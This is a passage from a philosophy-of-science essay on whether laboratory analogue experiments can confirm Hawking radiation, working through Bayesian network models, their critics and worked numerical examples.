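One success raises the probability of the target effect above 0.5, the rough threshold that Evans and Thébault suggest for a well-supported theory. For the sceptic in the last column, the same success raises it by less than one percentage point. Ten independent successes would bring even the sceptic most of the way to the threshold.

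### Why more experiments eventually stop helping

However many experiments succeed, the probability in this example cannot exceed 0.9, because the experiments can at most convince someone that X is true, and the target then has only a 0.9 chance of showing the effect.

*What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* had already suggested that successes in varied media would make physicists more confident of universality, without settling how significant the resulting support would be. The 2019 model gives an upper limit. As the number of successes grows, the total increase in the probability of M approaches

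$$P(\text{not-}X)\times\big[P(M\mid X)-P(M\mid \text{not-}X)\big]$$

where P(not-X) is the probability before any experiment. In the simplified example this is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, which added to 0.48 gives 0.9. Someone who was nearly certain of X from the start has little to gain, because most of the effect of X on their opinion about black holes is already there.

Confidence can approach its limit after only a few experiments. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* plots a case in which M is more probable by 0.8 if X is true than if it is false, and each success is 1.9 times as probable if X is true. If the initial probability of X is between 0.5 and 0.9, four successes provide between 86% and 92% of all the support that experiments could ever provide. A physicist who found the universality arguments fairly convincing would therefore want results from a few different media but might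 not care much about results from a tenth medium.

Dardashti and colleagues take the limit to show that no realistic range of laboratory experiments could be conclusive about black holes. Whether it shows this depends on P(M | X), which someone has to choose before doing the calculation. A value of 0.9 gives a limit of 0.9, and a value of 0.999 would give a limit of 0.999. Physicists have to decide how high the limit is from what they know about black holes, since the mathematics guarantees only that there is one.

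### Which medium teaches more

According to another theorem, the more confident we already are in the framework for a laboratory system, the less we learn about black holes from an experiment on it. Physicists understand Bose–Einstein condensates better than superfluid helium-3, a liquid that flows without friction at very low temperatures. Other things being equal, helium-3 would therefore be the better choice.

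Suppose X has a probability of 0.6, and the target shows the effect with probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. The probability of the target effect is then 0.66. Suppose also that an experiment detects the effect 90% of the time if the framework for the medium is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong.

| Medium | P(A) if X is true | P(A) if X is false | P(A) overall | Target effect after a success |
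|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly understood | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Well understood | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Better understood only if X is true | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

An experiment on a well-understood medium provides little evidence about X, because the framework describing the medium would probably be right whether or not X is true. The experiment is therefore almost as likely to succeed if X is false as if it is true.

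The last row shows that the theorem is too sweeping as stated. Physicists there are more confident in the framework than in the first row (0.65 against 0.56), yet they learn slightly more from a success. Their confidence, P(A), follows from the probability of X and the two conditional probabilities in the table, and how much they learn depends on which of these changes. A success gives less support if they are more confident because they are surer that the framework would work even if X were false, and more support if they are surer that it works when X is true. The theorem also assumes that X is more probable than not, which the first simplified example does not.

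In the ideal medium, the effect would almost certainly appear if X were true and almost certainly not appear if X were false, and experimenters could recognise it. A medium is therefore not valuable just because it is poorly understood. Nappo and Cangiotti worry that nobody could recognise the effect in a medium they hardly understood. If they are right, *d*<sub>E</sub> would be small, which could cancel the medium's advantage.

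### The link to the target

The model cannot show whether X connects the laboratory to black holes, because whoever draws the network has already assumed the connection. In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich accept that the theorem follows from its conditions, but they question whether there should be an arrow from X to M at all. With the arrow in place, they say, enough laboratory work could make someone ever more certain that black holes radiate, without anyone observing one.

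Bartha (2022), in *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, illustrates the problem with a game. Someone tosses a coin out of sight. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads in each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they use coins biased towards tails. They take one box out of the room. A player opens the other box, tosses the coin inside and gets heads.

Suppose the original coin was fair and each biased coin lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. The probability that the missing box contains a coin biased towards heads then rises from 50% to 80%, although nobody has looked inside it. All four conditions of the theorem hold. But the player learns about the missing box only because the rules guarantee that both boxes contain the same kind of coin.

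If separate tosses had decided what went into each box, the probability would have stayed at 50%. If the player does not know which version of the game they are playing and gives each an even chance, one head raises the probability to 65%, and no number of heads can raise it past 75%. More tosses make the player surer of what is in the open box, but give no evidence about which version they are playing.

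A physicist is in a similar position. In the simplified example, "not universal" covers two situations. The effect might depend on small-scale details in every system, or it might be insensitive to them in all ordinary matter and depend on them only in black holes. Laboratory successes are just as likely in the second situation as if X is true.

Suppose, then, that the probability is 0.3 that the effect is universal, 0.3 that it is universal only in ordinary matter, and 0.4 that it is not universal even in ordinary matter. A success is twice as probable under either of the first two possibilities as under the third. The target shows the effect with probability 0.9 under the first possibility and 0.3 under the other two, so the starting probability that it shows the effect is still 0.48.

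| Successes | Original example | With black holes as a possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The experiments can eliminate the third possibility, but they leave the first two equally probable. To favor one of these over the other, physicists would need evidence about very short waves near black holes, or about short waves in spacetime generally.

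This version breaks the original assumption that successes are independent once we know that X is false. If X is false but the first few media have shown the effect, ordinary matter probably shares it, so the next medium will probably show it too. This assumption accounts for the whole difference between a limit of 0.90 and one of 0.60.

Redefining X does not remove the difficulty. If X covers only ordinary matter, laboratory successes support it strongly, but it may imply little about black holes. Extending X to include black holes means it implies a great deal about them, but the successes then support it less, because they would also occur if black holes were an exception.

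### Templates and local facts

A general model of analogy may be the wrong tool. According to Norton's material theory, every induction depends on facts about its subject. Norton therefore holds that no formal scheme can determine in general which properties carry over from one system to another. In his view, any scheme will fit some cases badly, and adding detail will still leave gaps. An analogy works because of a fact that covers both systems, which Norton calls the fact of analogy. Scientists discover this fact by studying the two systems, not by consulting rules.

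Bartha agrees that an argument's strength depends mostly on local facts, but thinks formal models can still show what kind of fact an argument needs. He compares arguments of three strengths.

Engineers can use a small model ship to predict the drag on a full-sized one. In the nineteenth century William Froude found that the two are comparable when they have the same value of

$$F=\frac{v}{\sqrt{lg}}$$

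where *v* is the ship's speed, *l* the length of its hull and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The drag due to waves and eddies is then proportional to the cube of the length. For a model one twenty-fifth as long as the ship, engineers tow it at one fifth of the ship's speed and multiply this part of the drag by 25³, or 15,625. The prediction is reliable because engineers knew the law that connects the two ships before they towed the model.

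At the other extreme, physicists around 1870 wondered whether hydrogen emits light at particular frequencies for the same reason a string produces particular notes. They had no established law covering both, and hoped the analogy would lead them to one. A string's frequencies are whole-number multiples of the lowest. In 1871 George Stoney found that some of hydrogen's frequencies had whole-number ratios, but the numbers were 20, 27 and 32, and many of the expected frequencies were missing. The analogy gave physicists a reason to investigate the idea, but what they found counted against it.

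Bartha's intermediate case is spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles gradually die. People get it when a gene called SMN1 is faulty. People also have up to four copies of a backup gene, SMN2, and the more working SMN2 they have, the more slowly the cells die. Mice have no backup gene. A mouse with one good copy of SMN1's equivalent stays healthy, and one with two faulty copies dies before birth, so no mouse gets the disease naturally. Researchers therefore delete one copy and alter the other to resemble human SMN2. These mice develop the disease, and experiments on them have helped produce treatments for people.

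The researchers began with the broad fact that mice and people share most of their genes, then used what they knew about both species to find a narrower fact that applied to this disease. Bartha thinks this kind of argument can raise the probability of a conclusion about people. The black hole argument would need a similarly well-supported generalisation, and it is unclear how physicists could establish one without access to black holes. Treating X as only possible, instead of assuming it, does not help, because the network itself still guarantees the connection.

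Bartha still allows that general theory, or what astronomers can observe about black holes, might yet supply the missing generalisation. And an argument that only makes a hypothesis plausible still affects its starting probability, and therefore how strongly we end up believing it.

Bartha's models are much less precise than the 2019 network, and nobody could use them to calculate that a probability rises from 0.48 to 0.58. But they rightly direct attention to what physicists know about the connection and how they know it.

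### Evidence from another system

In *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter apply the 2019 model to other subjects and get some strange results. Any claim that affects two systems can serve as X. The Big Bang is a common cause of everything in the universe, so evidence about almost anything would slightly support hypotheses about almost everything else. They note that this support might be small enough to ignore. If so, showing that evidence raises a probability means little without showing how much it raises it.

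Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter also imagine a patient choosing between two drugs. The first cured 80% of the people who took it. The second cured 95% of rats, and doctors using the 2019 model calculate that it should cure 80% of people. Nearly everyone would take the first drug, although the two have the same calculated chance of working. They suggest that we hesitate to count the rat results as evidence about people. The patient may instead distrust the numbers that went into the doctors' calculation.

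In another of their examples, a result in rats raises the probability of a hypothesis about people by 0.053, while a direct test on people raises it by 0.048. They think this conflicts with scientific practice, but it is hardly surprising that good evidence from rats raises the probability more than a very poor direct test. The direct test gives a positive result 55% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 45% of the time if it is false.

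For readers whom these cases trouble, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter offer a different model, in which only evidence from within a system can confirm a hypothesis about that system. It has two steps. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a drug works in people, and *D* a positive result in a human trial that nobody has yet done. The rat results change the probability that the trial would succeed, from *P*(*D*) to a new value *P*\*(*D*). Researchers then calculate

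$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P(H\mid D)\,P^*(D)+P(H\mid \text{not-}D)\,P^*(\text{not-}D)$$

This method of learning from uncertain evidence is called Jeffrey conditionalisation, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On this model, results from rats cannot support the hypothesis more than a successful human trial would.

The model achieves this, but it can make good analogue evidence nearly worthless. In the example with the poor trial, the probability of *H* starts at 0.575. The rat results raise the chance of a positive human trial by only about half a percentage point, because the trial is so unreliable. The two-step formula then raises the probability of *H* by about 0.0005, a hundredth of the increase in the 2019 model. It is hard to see why the poor quality of a human trial that nobody has done should weaken good evidence from rats so much. To apply the model to black holes, physicists would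 also have to imagine a direct test of Hawking radiation and estimate how reliable it would be.

Gebharter and Osimani (2025), in *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, report another odd feature of the 2019 model. Greater confidence that the source and target are similar can reduce how much the source's results confirm a hypothesis about the target. They propose an alternative model in which confidence in the similarity and the degree of confirmation always rise and fall together, and conclude that the two models describe different kinds of analogical inference.

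The simplified example shows how this can happen if we treat the probability of X as confidence in the similarity. If X starts at 0.5, one success raises the probability of the target effect by 0.10, from 0.60 to 0.70. If X starts at 0.9, the same success raises it by only 0.03, from 0.84 to 0.87. The person who was surer of the similarity gains less but still ends up more confident. This seems right for someone who wants to know what to believe about the target, but the increase is less suitable as a measure of how good a guide the source is.

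In *Bayesian Confirmation from Analog Models*, Beebe and Poellinger (2017) use another case in physics to argue that ordinary Bayesian networks cannot fully express reasoning by analogy, and they extend the networks to do so. But even with a better way to represent the connection between two systems, scientists would still have to find out whether that connection exists.

### When starting probabilities are good enough

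The numbers in all these examples depend heavily on how confident someone is at the start. Linnemann and Wüthrich examine how physicists study gravitational waves to work out when this dependence is a defect.

Physicists use about 15 quantities to describe a merger of two black holes, including their masses, spins and position in the sky, and estimate them with Bayes' rule. In the early years they knew little about which values were common, so they chose starting probabilities that reflected this ignorance and tested how much their conclusions changed with different choices. Their estimates of the spins and the mass ratio were especially sensitive to the choice, which they took as a reason to collect more data.

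As detections accumulated, physicists could replace these starting probabilities. They used the whole catalogue to estimate how masses and spins are distributed among merging black holes, then analysed each merger again with that distribution as the starting point. This sometimes changed the results a good deal. For a merger detected on 29 July 2017, the first analysis had excluded zero for the effective spin, which measures how far the black holes' spins line up with their orbit, but the new analysis allowed it. One estimate of the heavier black hole's mass also fell from about 45 to 38 times that of the Sun. Physicists still had to assume a general form for the distribution, but they had far more evidence for their starting probabilities than before.

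Linnemann and Wüthrich conclude that physicists tolerate dependence on starting probabilities if they have good grounds for those probabilities, and that stronger dependence requires better grounds. When the grounds are weak, physicists treat even a large increase in confidence as a reason to investigate further, whereas a small increase may count as confirmation when the grounds are strong. This conclusion rests on a single case study, as they acknowledge, but it is sensible, because an increase from 0.48 to 0.58 means little if equally reasonable starting probabilities would have given an increase of 0.006.

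By this standard, they argue, the laboratory experiments do not confirm Hawking's prediction. The increase in confidence depends strongly on the probability of X and on how much X matters to black holes. X's relevance to black holes remains decisive however many media show the effect, because it also limits the total increase. Only the universality arguments support a value for that relevance, and nobody in the debate regards them as conclusive.

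Defenders of the 2019 model can reply that the exact numbers affect only the size of the increase, which is positive whenever the four conditions hold. This is a strength of the theorem, but it does not help anyone who doubts the second condition, that X makes M more probable, or who suspects that black holes are an exception and so doubts that successes favour X by much.

Gravitational-wave astronomers improved their starting probabilities by detecting hundreds more mergers, so later observations of the target corrected the assumptions behind earlier ones. Experiments with more gases and fibres cannot do the same for Hawking radiation, because they add observations of laboratory systems, not of black holes.

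After five successes in different media, someone who accepts the numbers in the simplified example gives the target effect a probability of 0.86. Someone who takes seriously that black holes may be an exception gives it 0.59, and someone who started with X at 0.01 gives it 0.45. Someone who also started at 0.48 but sees no connection between the media and black holes stays at 0.48. All four have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same results. The 2019 model shows that laboratory results can support a claim about black holes if there is a connection of the right kind. How much they support it depends on which of these starting points is most reasonable, which physicists have to judge from what they can learn about very short waves.
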